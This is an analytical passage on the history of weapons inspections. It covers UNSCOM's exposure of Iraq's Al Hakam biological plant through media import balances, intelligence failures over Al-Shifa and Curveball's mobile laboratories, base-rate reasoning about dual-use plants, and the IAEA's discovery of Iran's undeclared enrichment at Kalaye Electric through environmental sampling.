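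Some of the design was too elaborate for an animal feed plant. The plans included expensive filters for the air entering and leaving the animal house, which would be needed if the animals were infected with dangerous microbes but not if they were only used to test feed. Iraq said the filters were to stop animal diseases from spreading. A supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories, which Iraq denied. When inspectors asked for the laboratory building's ventilation plan, they were told that page was lost.

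Al Hakam's declared purpose made even less sense economically. Rihab Taha, the plant's director from 1992, said Iraq needed at least 200,000 tonnes of this kind of protein a year. In 1993, its best full year, the plant made 9.8 tonnes from brewery waste, about one twenty-thousandth of that amount. Iraq planned a larger unit that would make about 500 tonnes a year, but it would have taken 400 such units to meet the demand Taha described.

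Sanctions explain part of the low output. Spare parts were scarce, and the breweries that supplied the waste had cut production to a quarter of its earlier level. But some breweries already had equipment to dry the waste into feed themselves, so there was little apparent reason to truck it to a plant in the desert. The armed forces' industrial commission ran the project, not the Ministry of Agriculture.

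Al Hakam made 40 to 50 tonnes of pesticide a year. Farmers disliked it because they had to apply it by hand, one plant at a time. In a test in July 1995, three batches killed fewer than a quarter of the moth larvae exposed to them. The researcher who ran such tests said he never followed up disappointing results with Al Hakam. UNSCOM's own laboratory analysis found that nearly all its samples lacked the gene that makes the bacteria poisonous to insects.

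UNMOVIC later pointed out that the bacteria might have lost the gene during production, since one colony still had it. UNSCOM had not sampled the original stock, which could have helped settle the question. The pesticide's poor quality is therefore weaker evidence of deception than it first appears, though a business that depended on selling the product would presumably have tried to find the cause.

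### The report that cleared the site

In 1991, inspectors suspected that Iraq had planned Al Hakam as the next stage of its biological weapons program, but they had no proof that the plant had made anything dangerous. It had little equipment to stop microbes from escaping, and they assumed this ruled out work with dangerous ones. UNSCOM made only one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993.

In April 1994 a 21-person team visited 30 biological sites to check Iraq's latest declarations. Its internal report recommended that UNSCOM keep monitoring Al Hakam, but concluded that the plant could not produce biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. The report also cleared three vaccine plants and said that UNSCOM now knew everything important about Iraq's biological activities. These conclusions angered some members of the team and UNSCOM's biological analysts, according to *Iraq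 and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007), a draft chronology that relies here on a memoir by the former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan.

The critics had good reason to object. The containment argument showed at most that Al Hakam would have been a dangerous place to make weapons, and Iraq did not have to protect its workers to the standard of the inspectors' own laboratories. UNSCOM later treated safety features as evidence of a weapons program, citing the air filters in the original design as excessive for a feed plant. Both observations could be accurate, because the plans called for more protection than inspectors found in the finished buildings. But an inspector who expected a weapons plant to be well sealed would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those buildings. One of the vaccine plants the report cleared, Al Dawrah in Baghdad, had also made a biological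 agent in 1990.

### Forty-two tonnes of growth media

UNSCOM made more progress by examining what Iraq had bought, including growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow microbes. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a plant producing biological agents needs much more. *New Era Threat*, an account of the Iraqi program, dates the first breakthrough to late 1994, when UNSCOM discovered how much growth media the import office had ordered. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) records that some of the information came from Iraq's former suppliers. Iraq could not hide or destroy the suppliers' files the way it could its own.

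UNSCOM published its calculation, which covered only 1988 imports, in an April 1995 report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995). *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, The Trench's introduction to a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives a later total for all imports before 1991. Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, and the last row of the table is based on that figure.

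| | Imports of 1988 | All imports before 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 39 tonnes | 42 tonnes |
| Found by inspectors | 22 tonnes | 22 tonnes |
| Missing | 17 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Years of hospital use that the missing media would cover | At least 85 | At least 100 |

The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. At no more than 200 kilograms a year, the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms in five years, so even if they had needed every type Iraq bought, about 38 of the 39 tonnes would have expired.

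Iraq said that the import office had bought the media for hospitals and had made a one-time mistake about the quantity and packaging. The details made this hard to believe. Media spoil quickly after opening, so hospitals normally buy packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. The 1988 imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and a single large drum held at least half a year's supply for every hospital in the country. The order covered only a few of the types hospitals use and left out the most common ones.

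The Ministry of Health had meanwhile kept buying small packs through its own import division. It bought a few kilograms of two kinds of media only months after the other office had imported more than two tonnes of the same kinds. UNSCOM also learned that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, which was hard to reconcile with a single mistake.

Iraq said that it had sent the drums of missing media to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them after the Gulf War. Riots did break out in much of the country in 1991, but by Iraq's account none of the media had gone to places without riots, such as Baghdad, where inspectors might have found some left over. Nobody had sent replacements to the hospitals that supposedly lost their stocks, although tonnes of the same media were still in storage. Iraq produced documents to show that health officials had received the drums,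 then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

The balance ruled out Iraq's claim that the media were for hospitals. Even if Iraq had understated hospital use by a factor of ten, the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted more than eight years. The balance did not show what had happened to the missing media, or that Iraq had put anything into a weapon.

### What Iraq admitted, and when

According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM had concluded by early 1995 that Iraq built Al Hakam specifically for biological weapons. In March, Iraq still declared only a small defensive research program with ten staff. On 1 July it admitted making large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. On 17 August, ten days after Hussein Kamel left for Jordan, Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads and used other sites. These dates come from UNSCOM's next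 report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

UNSCOM had therefore obtained the admission about Al Hakam before Kamel defected. The calculation was probably not the only reason Iraq made it. The evidence had made the old story useless, but Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions. In May its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to address the biological question if the prospects for lifting them looked good.

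UNSCOM also distrusted the replacement, because it thought Iraq had adjusted its July figures for agent production and media use to match the gap described in the April report. Publishing a material balance generally has this weakness, since it shows the inspected party which total a false account has to reach.

In 1996, inspectors found anthrax spores at a dump on the Al Hakam site. That summer Iraq demolished the whole complex under UN supervision. Nasser al-Hindawi, a former head of the weapons program who had also run the plant, told CNN in 2003 that he had been ordered to call the plant peaceful, but that "the inspectors were not fooled".

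Iraq had fooled inspectors at Al Dawrah, a genuine vaccine factory that a foreign company had built to fight foot-and-mouth disease. The weapons program took over the factory in 1990, put up some brick walls and made botulinum toxin there. By the time inspectors arrived in 1991, it was back with the Ministry of Agriculture. They recognized that it could make biological agents, but saw no changes to the original design and judged it legitimate. The program had also used an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah, without needing to change it significantly. Intelligence agencies had not suspected either site, and none of the suspected sites they sent inspectors to turned out to belong to the program.

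Comparing a plant with its declared purpose works best when the plant was designed for something else. Al Dawrah was a real vaccine factory, so its size, equipment and location all fit that purpose. Extensive sampling might have revealed its temporary use for weapons work, but UNSCOM did not try this there before 1995. To guard against a repeat, UNSCOM ended up monitoring 79 biological sites across Iraq, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies.

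### Seven kinds of mismatch

The evidence from Al Hakam suggests indicators that inspectors could look for at other dual-use plants, though each could also have an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Example from Al Hakam | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity** | At least 195 years' worth of hospital media imported in one year | Someone ordered the wrong amount |
| **Utilities** | Expensive air filters planned for an animal house | The owner wanted to protect livestock from disease |
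| **Siting** | A desert plant that depended on trucks for water and raw materials | Land was cheap, or neighbours would object to the smell |
| **Guarding** | Anti-aircraft units around a feed factory | The country had recently been at war and protected its industry |
| **Staffing** | A director who had led military research on dangerous microbes | Few other people in the country knew how to run such a plant |
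| **Products** | Pesticide that killed few insects | The bacteria lost a gene during production |
| **Accounts** | "Recreated" delivery records, and false papers about where equipment would go | Riots destroyed the originals, and the buyer lied to get round export controls |

These seven indicators should not be counted as independent evidence, because some may share a cause. If, for illustration, each were twice as likely at a weapons plant as at a civilian one, seven independent indicators would favour the weapons explanation by 2⁷, or 128 to 1. But a civilian plant that belonged to the armed forces might well have a remote site, guards and a director with a military background because of that ownership. Counting those three as one indicator would reduce the figure to 2⁵, or 32 to 1. It would fall further if the owner's general secrecy also explained the poor accounts.

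The indicators also differ in strength. Factories in a militarized state are commonly guarded, so anti-aircraft guns are fairly weak evidence. The media imports were much stronger evidence because UNSCOM could compare suppliers' records, the stocks it counted and the hospitals' normal purchases. It could also test the innocent explanation that the huge order was a mistake, because the Ministry of Health would then have had little reason to go on buying the same media in small packs.

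A poor account can show that an owner is lying about the past without showing that anything dangerous remains. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 but kept few records of it, and in 2002 and 2003 some governments wrongly treated such gaps in its account as signs of surviving weapons.

### The nuclear program beside the inspected reactors

Iraq's nuclear program exposed a different problem, because its declarations left out whole facilities. Iraq had joined the NPT, and before the Gulf War IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. During the 1980s, Iraq secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. It was also building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

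The ceasefire terms that created UNSCOM also gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, its inspectors followed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site and photographed them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment program in early July. In September inspectors found documents on nuclear weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days when they refused to give up the documents.

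The declared fuel was still accounted for after the war, so the material balance from the earlier inspections was largely accurate, but it did not cover Iraq's undeclared enrichment work. Iraq's declaration of its fuel was *correct*, meaning that what it listed was there, but its declarations were not *complete*, because they left that work out. Inspectors can check correctness by counting and measuring what a state has listed, but to check completeness they have to look for signs of what is missing.

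The IAEA already had some legal authority to do this, since Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material and allowed special inspections at undeclared places. In practice, the agency had concentrated on declared sites. In 1992 its board confirmed its right to carry out special inspections, and the agency then spent several years working out what else it needed. It could not copy the arrangements in Iraq, which had accepted them after losing a war. UNMOVIC later judged that inspectors elsewhere were unlikely to get the same power to go anywhere at any time.

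In May 1997 the board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts and certain research that uses no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to visit these and other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium that a clean-up may have missed.

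With this information, the IAEA can compare a state's declarations with its purchases, scientific papers and satellite images, much as UNSCOM compared Al Hakam with the needs of a feed factory. A state that imports enrichment equipment but declares no enrichment work has a discrepancy to explain. The protocol would have given inspectors access to the other buildings at Tuwaitha, but they would still have needed a reason to look at Tarmiya to find the plant there. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government with an undeclared plant can refuse to sign.

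## Civilian plants wrongly taken for weapons sites, 1998–2003

UNSCOM exposed the cover story at Al Hakam by comparing the plant with its declared purpose, but the same kind of comparison can also make a legitimate factory look like a weapons site. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was involved in chemical weapons work. In 2002 and 2003 it accused Iraq of hiding weapons work in civilian plants and on trucks. The main accusations against Iraq were false, and the public evidence against the Sudanese factory has never been convincing.

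### A soil sample in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. President Clinton said the factory "was involved in the production of materials for chemical weapons" (Karon, 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*).

The physical evidence was one soil sample that a CIA operative had collected outside the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. According to *The New York Review of Books*, the CIA thought that only VX production could explain the quantity. But the World Socialist Web Site (1998), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the international body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty disputed the American claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use.

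American officials also thought the factory looked suspicious. One told reporters that it sold no commercial products officials had seen, had a secured perimeter and was patrolled by the military. The Independent quoted him as saying, "It's an unusual pharmaceutical facility." Journalists who arrived within hours found otherwise. Germany's ambassador, Werner Daum, told his government the same day that the plant mainly made medicines such as antibiotics and malaria drugs, according to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. The plant also had a UN-approved contract to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that Kroll Associates, an investigations firm working for the owner, found no more security than a chemical plant would normally have.

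The owner, Salah Idris, also commissioned tests of the Al-Shifa ruins. An American chemist, Thomas Tullius, had samples taken from 13 places, including the septic tank. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, explains that EMPTA breaks down within days in Sudanese soil, so its absence would have meant little by itself. But its breakdown product probably lasts for years, and British scientists had found a similar residue in a Kurdish village four years after a chemical attack. None of the Al-Shifa samples contained EMPTA or its breakdown product.

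That is good evidence against regular production at the factory, even though the owner paid for it. It is weaker evidence that no one briefly kept a small amount there. EMPTA's rapid breakdown also raises a question about the American result, because the laboratory analysed its sample a month after the operative collected it. The sample may have contained a lot of EMPTA at first, or the CIA may have stored it in a way that preserved the chemical. The government released too little information for outsiders to tell.

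Even if the American analysis was right, the EMPTA might not have come from the factory. The arms control researcher Michael Barletta pointed out that someone could have stored or transported it nearby. Human Rights Watch (1998) added that the sample showed only that the chemical had been present months before the attack, not what the factory was doing in August.

### The links to bin Laden

The case against Al-Shifa also relied on a mistake about who owned it. The factory belonged to Idris, a businessman who had bought it earlier in 1998. American officials believed that it was part of Sudan's military industry and that Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan until 1996, had invested in that industry. They then alleged that Idris himself had ties to bin Laden, and the US government froze his American bank accounts. He sued, and in 1999 the government released the money without defending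 the freeze in court. Judges later dismissed his claims over the bombing without deciding whether the plant had made weapons.

The wider suspicion about Sudan may have had more substance. OODA Loop (2004), summarizing the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, reports that White House counterterrorism staff believed bin Laden had access to VX made in Sudan. Jamal al-Fadl, a former bin Laden associate, later described chemical weapons activity at Hilat Koko, a different site in Khartoum, so the United States may have bombed the wrong place.

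Human Rights Watch thought the older allegations about Sudan deserved an international investigation. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so inspectors had no treaty right to visit. After the attack, Sudan asked the UN Security Council to investigate Al-Shifa, but the United States rejected the request and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse its sample.

### Trucks, tubes and castor oil

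UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, reviewed the evidence in 2005. Its *Case Study* concludes that these judgments were wrong and that the agencies should have seen how weak their evidence was.

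The claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again relied mainly on satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts reasoned that the trucks indicated chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. If, for illustration, each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right given the one before, all three would have only a 51 percent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Investigators later found that one of the most suspicious depots had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. The commission suggests that the trucks could have been used to carry water or fight fires.

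The apparent increase in truck traffic was also doubtful. It began in March 2002, the same month that the United States started photographing many more Iraqi sites. American satellites had not regularly covered some of the depots before, so analysts had no earlier level of activity to compare with. They may have seen more trucks only because they had more photographs.

Other indicators misled them too:

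| What analysts noticed | What they suspected | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| **Imports of strong aluminium tubes** | Centrifuges for enriching uranium | The tubes matched those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996 |
| **New chlorine capacity** | Ingredients for chemical weapons | The country was short of chlorine, and its plants had corroded equipment |
| **Levelled topsoil at a depot** | An attempt to hide traces | Routine work could explain it |
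| **Former weapons staff running chemical plants** | A revived program | None of the 30 leading scientists interviewed admitted to weapons work after 1990, and no direct link to a program emerged |

The case of a castor oil factory near Fallujah was more ambiguous. Castor beans contain the poison ricin, and one source claimed that the factory's oil could be used to make sarin, an unrelated nerve agent. Analysts knew this was wrong, but they kept the report and assumed the source had meant both poisons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, learned that the factory had sold five tons of oil to a drug company, which returned it all as unfit for medical use. When production ended in 2002, barrels of oil were still unsold. Poor products had helped expose Al Hakam, but under sanctions ordinary Iraqi factories could make poor products too. The group also heard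 that an employee had said the beans were for poison, so some suspicion remained.

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

"Curveball" was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told German intelligence. He said that Iraq made biological weapons on trailers to evade inspectors and that it hid the trailers at plants that cleaned and treated crop seed.

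The story was believable partly because much of the background was true. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, a set of annexes to its report, confirms that Iraq built ten such seed plants in the 1990s. Some of the engineers had also worked on the animal feed equipment at Al Hakam. Iraqi officials had discussed a mobile weapons system in 1987 before choosing a fixed plant. Curveball knew about the seed project from his job, so he could describe real people and places.

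German intelligence would not let the Americans question the Iraqi defector known as Curveball, saying among other things that he spoke no English. An American who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. The DIA did not try to check his reliability because it saw itself as a "conduit" for his reports. By 2001, two foreign intelligence services had noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

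Three other sources appeared to confirm the story, with one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and the October estimate used it. Another took back his account a year later. In autumn 2002 a German official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball himself might be a fabricator. CIA officers argued about him that winter, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts, and he presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

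Curveball also influenced judgments about weapons he had never described. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence". The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* calls his story the centerpiece of the commission's report.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group questioned more than 60 people who might have known about the trailers, and none supported Curveball's story. At Djerf al-Nadaf, one of the main sites he had named, investigators found a real seed plant. Walls two metres high blocked the supposed vehicle entrances, and the building showed no sign of doors there. At another plant, the doorways were too low for the trailers. Records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.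 When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the walls at Djerf al-Nadaf. The agency withdrew his reports and concluded that he had probably lied to get asylum.

American and allied forces captured two trailers in northern Iraq, and in May 2003 the CIA called them probable biological weapons plants. Curveball said he recognized some of the parts. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for artillery weather balloons. The equipment had safety fittings for a flammable gas, but it could not keep out stray microbes, as growing a biological agent would require. The company that built the trailers had listed a hydrogen production station in Iraq's December 2002 declaration to UN inspectors.

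### Why true denials did not help

The commission thinks it was reasonable for analysts to assume at first that Iraq was still hiding something, because it had hidden so much before and after the 1991 war. But they went wrong when they began to treat contrary evidence as further deception. When Iraq said that the aluminium tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. The CIA wrote in a memorandum that years of fruitless searches indicated that the mobile laboratories were "well hidden".

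This reasoning made the theory almost impossible to disprove. If finding the laboratories would have been evidence for the program, failing to find them should have counted at least slightly against it. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) makes a similar point about the more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 that had not found large hidden stores.

Iraq made its own position worse by continuing to lie about details. In 1991, staff from its biological program dumped deactivated anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. They hid this from the inspectors, mainly because they feared what the regime would do if it found out, and the truth emerged only after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group says this deception "prevented any possibility of the UN accepting the Iraqi account". Iraq truthfully said it no longer had the weapons, but gave a partly false account of how it had got rid of them.

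A complete account may have been too much to expect. Conetta notes that the Pentagon itself had about $1 trillion in untraceable bookkeeping entries at the end of 2002 and had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits.

Analysts could sometimes check a denial against evidence instead of relying on their opinion of the person who made it. The October 2002 estimate warned that Iraqi drones might threaten the United States, because a purchasing agent had tried to buy software for them that mapped the country. He said he had ordered it by accident from a web page that also offered autopilots. A CIA analyst checked the page, did not find the software offered there and decided he was lying. The analyst then learned that the page had changed and that an earlier version matched his story. By March 2003 the CIA was telling policymakers that it was unsure whether he had meant to order the software.

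*Biological Warfare*, the Iraq Survey Group's main chapter on the subject, reports that the Iraqi intelligence service ran secret laboratories in Baghdad that UN inspectors never knew about. The service developed poisons for assassinations and tested them on people until the mid-1990s, but the group found no evidence linking these tests to military weapons. The group also judged that Iraq could have started a basic biological weapons program within weeks or months of deciding to, but found no sign that it was doing so. A state drug factory at Samarra, for example, had undeclared tanks that Iraq might have adapted, but they had apparently stood unused since the 1970s. American agencies mistook this latent capability for an active program.

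The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. As the Arms Control Association points out, the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report does not establish how much they were to blame.

### A search through 1,000 plants

Even careful analysts can mistake many civilian plants for weapons sites when weapons plants are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 dual-use plants, 2 of which are military. Suppose also that guarded perimeters appear at 90 percent of military plants and 5 percent of civilian ones, and concealed purchases at 60 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

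| Plants | Military | Civilian | Chance that one of them is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| Guarded | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 | 1.8 ÷ 51.7 = about 3.5% |
| Guarded with concealed purchases, if the indicators are independent | 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 | 49.9 × 0.01 = 0.499 | 1.08 ÷ 1.579 = about 68% |
| Guarded with concealed purchases, if every civilian plant that conceals purchases is also guarded | 1.08 | 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 | 1.08 ÷ 11.06 = about 10% |

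A guarded perimeter is 18 times as common at military plants as at civilian ones, yet more than 96 percent of guarded plants are civilian because there are far more civilian plants. If a guarded plant also conceals its purchases, the chance that it is military rises to 68 percent. This figure assumes that the two indicators are independent, meaning that guarded civilian plants are no more likely than other civilian plants to conceal their purchases.

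Ordinary commercial secrecy often breaks that assumption, because a company that fears its rivals may both guard its site and hide its suppliers. Military ownership could have broken the assumption in a similar way at Al Hakam. In the last row of the table, each indicator is as rare among civilian plants as before, but the same secretive companies show both. The chance that a plant with both indicators is military therefore falls from 68 percent to about 10 percent.

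The intelligence on Iraq had the same weakness. Curveball's 100 reports were one man's story, and an ordinary ammunition depot could explain all of the trucks, guards and levelled soil. But analysts also started from a much higher probability than 2 in 1,000, because Iraq had run such programs before. If half of the plants in the example were military, a guarded perimeter alone would raise the chance that a plant was military to about 95 percent, so analysts who start that high will find almost any indicator convincing.

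A second indicator is most useful when the innocent explanation for the first cannot also explain it. At Al-Shifa, commercial caution could explain both a fence and a lack of visible customers. A sample from the factory's own drains, analysed by a second laboratory before the missile strike, would have been a much better test.

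## Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop and Natanz, 2002–2026

In August 2003 inspectors openly took samples inside a suspected building in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric workshop, which passed as a watch factory. The United States had lacked this kind of evidence at Al-Shifa. The samples contained enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, and in October Iran admitted that it had secretly tested centrifuges there.

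### The announcement about Natanz

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), told reporters in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, a heavy water plant at Arak and a second site near Natanz, in central Iran. The group said that officials passed off the Natanz construction as a project to stop the desert from spreading, and that a front company, which it called Kala Electric, was handling the work.

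The NCRI was the political wing of a movement that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, so it had a motive to make Iran look dangerous. It was right about Natanz's location and secrecy, and nearly right about the company's name, but it described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel and did not mention enrichment. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images of the site and concluded that it was probably a centrifuge enrichment plant.

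Some governments probably knew about Natanz before the NCRI's announcement. Press accounts say American intelligence was already watching the site, and some claim that Israel gave the exiles their information. The NCRI credits its own sources inside Iran. No government has released records that settle the matter.

The announcement allowed the IAEA to question Iran publicly. In September 2002 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an Iranian vice president whether the press reports were true, and they agreed on a visit. The visit was planned for October but took place in February 2003. The agency described what followed in three reports that year, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). At Natanz, Iran declared a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already installed, and a commercial plant for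 more than 50,000.

Building Natanz in secret may not have broken Iran's safeguards agreement. The rules Iran had accepted required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board had asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. Iran did not agree to this until 26 February 2003, days after ElBaradei's visit.

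Iran also had no duty to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts, but it did have to declare any test with uranium. It claimed that it had designed and built a plant for 50,000 centrifuges without ever testing a centrifuge with uranium. If that claim was false, Iran had violated its duty to declare such tests.

### No keys to the building

During the February visit, IAEA officials raised public reports of enrichment work at Kalaye Electric. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using nuclear material there or anywhere else in its centrifuge program. It refused a request to visit and take samples, arguing that only countries with an Additional Protocol in force had to allow this.

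In March Iran let inspectors see part of the site. Officials kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and no keys were available. The inspectors saw the whole workshop in May, but in July Iran again refused to let them take samples.

Iran finally allowed sampling between 9 and 12 August. The premises had changed considerably since March, and Iran said it was converting the workshop from a store into a laboratory. The IAEA's August 2003 report warned that the alterations might affect the accuracy of the samples. The samples still contained particles of high and low enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared material. The agency told Iran about the results on 16 September.

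In September 2003, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency gave Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted testing centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The tests ran from 1999 to 2002, and Iran said they had enriched uranium to 1.2 percent uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, power reactors commonly use 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent.

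The particles were only part of the evidence against Iran's earlier account. The IAEA's November 2003 report shows how several other statements had also failed:

| What Iran first said | What did not fit | What Iran later said |
|---|---|---|
| It began designing centrifuges in 1997, using published information | Experts recognized an early European design | It began in 1985, received foreign drawings around 1987 and imported about 2,000 parts |
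| It had never tested a centrifuge with uranium | Experts thought Natanz could not have got so far without such tests | It had run tests at Kalaye Electric |
| Leaking valves explained 1.9 kg of missing uranium gas | The agency's technical checks did not support this | It had used the gas in the tests |
| It had scrapped the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric | The equipment still existed | It had stored them elsewhere in Tehran, and it showed them to inspectors at Natanz |

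The missing gas came from a uranium shipment that Iran imported in 1991 without telling the agency and acknowledged only after the supplier country confirmed it. The shipment included 1,005 kilograms of the gas, so the missing 1.9 kilograms was less than 0.2 percent. Inspectors noticed the loss because one of the small cylinders was underweight. Iran blamed faulty valves and summer storage temperatures of up to 55°C.

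The experts' objection about testing was probably as important as the missing gas. They could doubt Iran's story without finding the test equipment, because other countries had not developed centrifuges the way Iran described. UNSCOM had similarly compared Al Hakam with ordinary feed plants. But an unusual engineering method is weaker evidence than a missing quantity, because a government might take risks that others had avoided.

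### How a wipe can reveal enrichment

*Environmental sampling* works because nuclear work leaves tiny traces that are hard to remove. When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms small particles that settle on floors, ducts and equipment. People can carry these particles elsewhere on their shoes and clothes. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals it in bags to keep out other dust. The IAEA sends the cloths to a network of laboratories under code numbers, so the analysts do not know which site each came from.

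A laboratory can measure all the uranium on a cloth together or examine individual particles. The second method is much better at finding hidden enrichment. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural uranium at 0.711 percent and one is enriched to 54 percent. The average is:

(999 × 0.711 + 1 × 54) ÷ 1,000 = about 0.764 percent

That is only slightly above natural uranium. To find the unusual particle, analysts locate uranium particles under a microscope or with a scanning beam. They then measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in individual particles with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. A particle at 54 percent stands out. The rarer isotopes can also help show whether two particles came from the same source.

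Repainting a room or replacing its floor may not be enough to hide what happened there, because the method can detect particles left behind. But a clean-up can remove most of the particles, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Finding a particle also does not establish where it was enriched, because it may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

### Contaminated parts from abroad

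Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at the Natanz pilot plant, in samples taken before Iran had introduced any uranium there. In August 2003 Iranian officials said that the particles must have come from imported centrifuge parts, which would have arrived contaminated if the supplier had used them to enrich uranium.

Blaming foreign parts helped Iran answer one accusation, but it contradicted Iran's earlier claim that its centrifuge program was its own work, based on published information. The parts had come through the Khan network, whose Pakistani source had been making highly enriched uranium for years.

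To test the explanation, the agency sampled imported and Iranian-made parts separately and asked other countries for help. It had already checked a similar claim by Iran, that depleted uranium found at two of its Tehran facilities might have come from imported containers. The agency compared the particles with samples from the countries that had sent the containers and concluded that this was possible.

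In February 2004, the IAEA reported that centrifuge parts made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low and highly enriched uranium. It was unclear why the two groups would differ if all the contamination had come from the imported parts, as Iran said. Pakistan later supplied some of its own centrifuge parts for comparison. In September 2005, the agency concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles came from abroad.

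Iran had therefore probably not made the highly enriched particles, which were the most alarming ones, but it had still lied about testing centrifuges. An analyst would have been wrong to treat those particles as proof that Iran was already producing bomb material, or to dismiss all the particles because imported parts could explain some of them.

### Uranium that Iran had recorded as lost

Iran had also exploited the allowance for losses in the material balance. In 1998 it reported losing 13.1 kilograms of depleted uranium oxide, about a quarter of a 50-kilogram shipment, during fuel research. In October 2003 it admitted using some of the material it had reported lost in secret experiments. It had put about 6.9 kilograms into samples for irradiation in its Tehran research reactor and separated a small amount of plutonium from some of them.

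Iran's nuclear material accounts had balanced because Iran reported some material as lost while still using it. Waste samples helped expose this in July 2003, when analysts found a depleted uranium compound that Iran said it had never produced. Iran then acknowledged making the compound from material it had reported as lost.

Inspectors also checked Iran's plans against their declared purpose. Iran said its planned reactor at Arak would make radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry. That work normally requires *hot cells*, heavily shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control, but the drawings showed none. Hot cells can also be used to separate plutonium, and public reports suggested that Iran was trying to buy equipment for them. Iran later said it planned to build hot cells but could not finish the design until it knew what equipment it could get.

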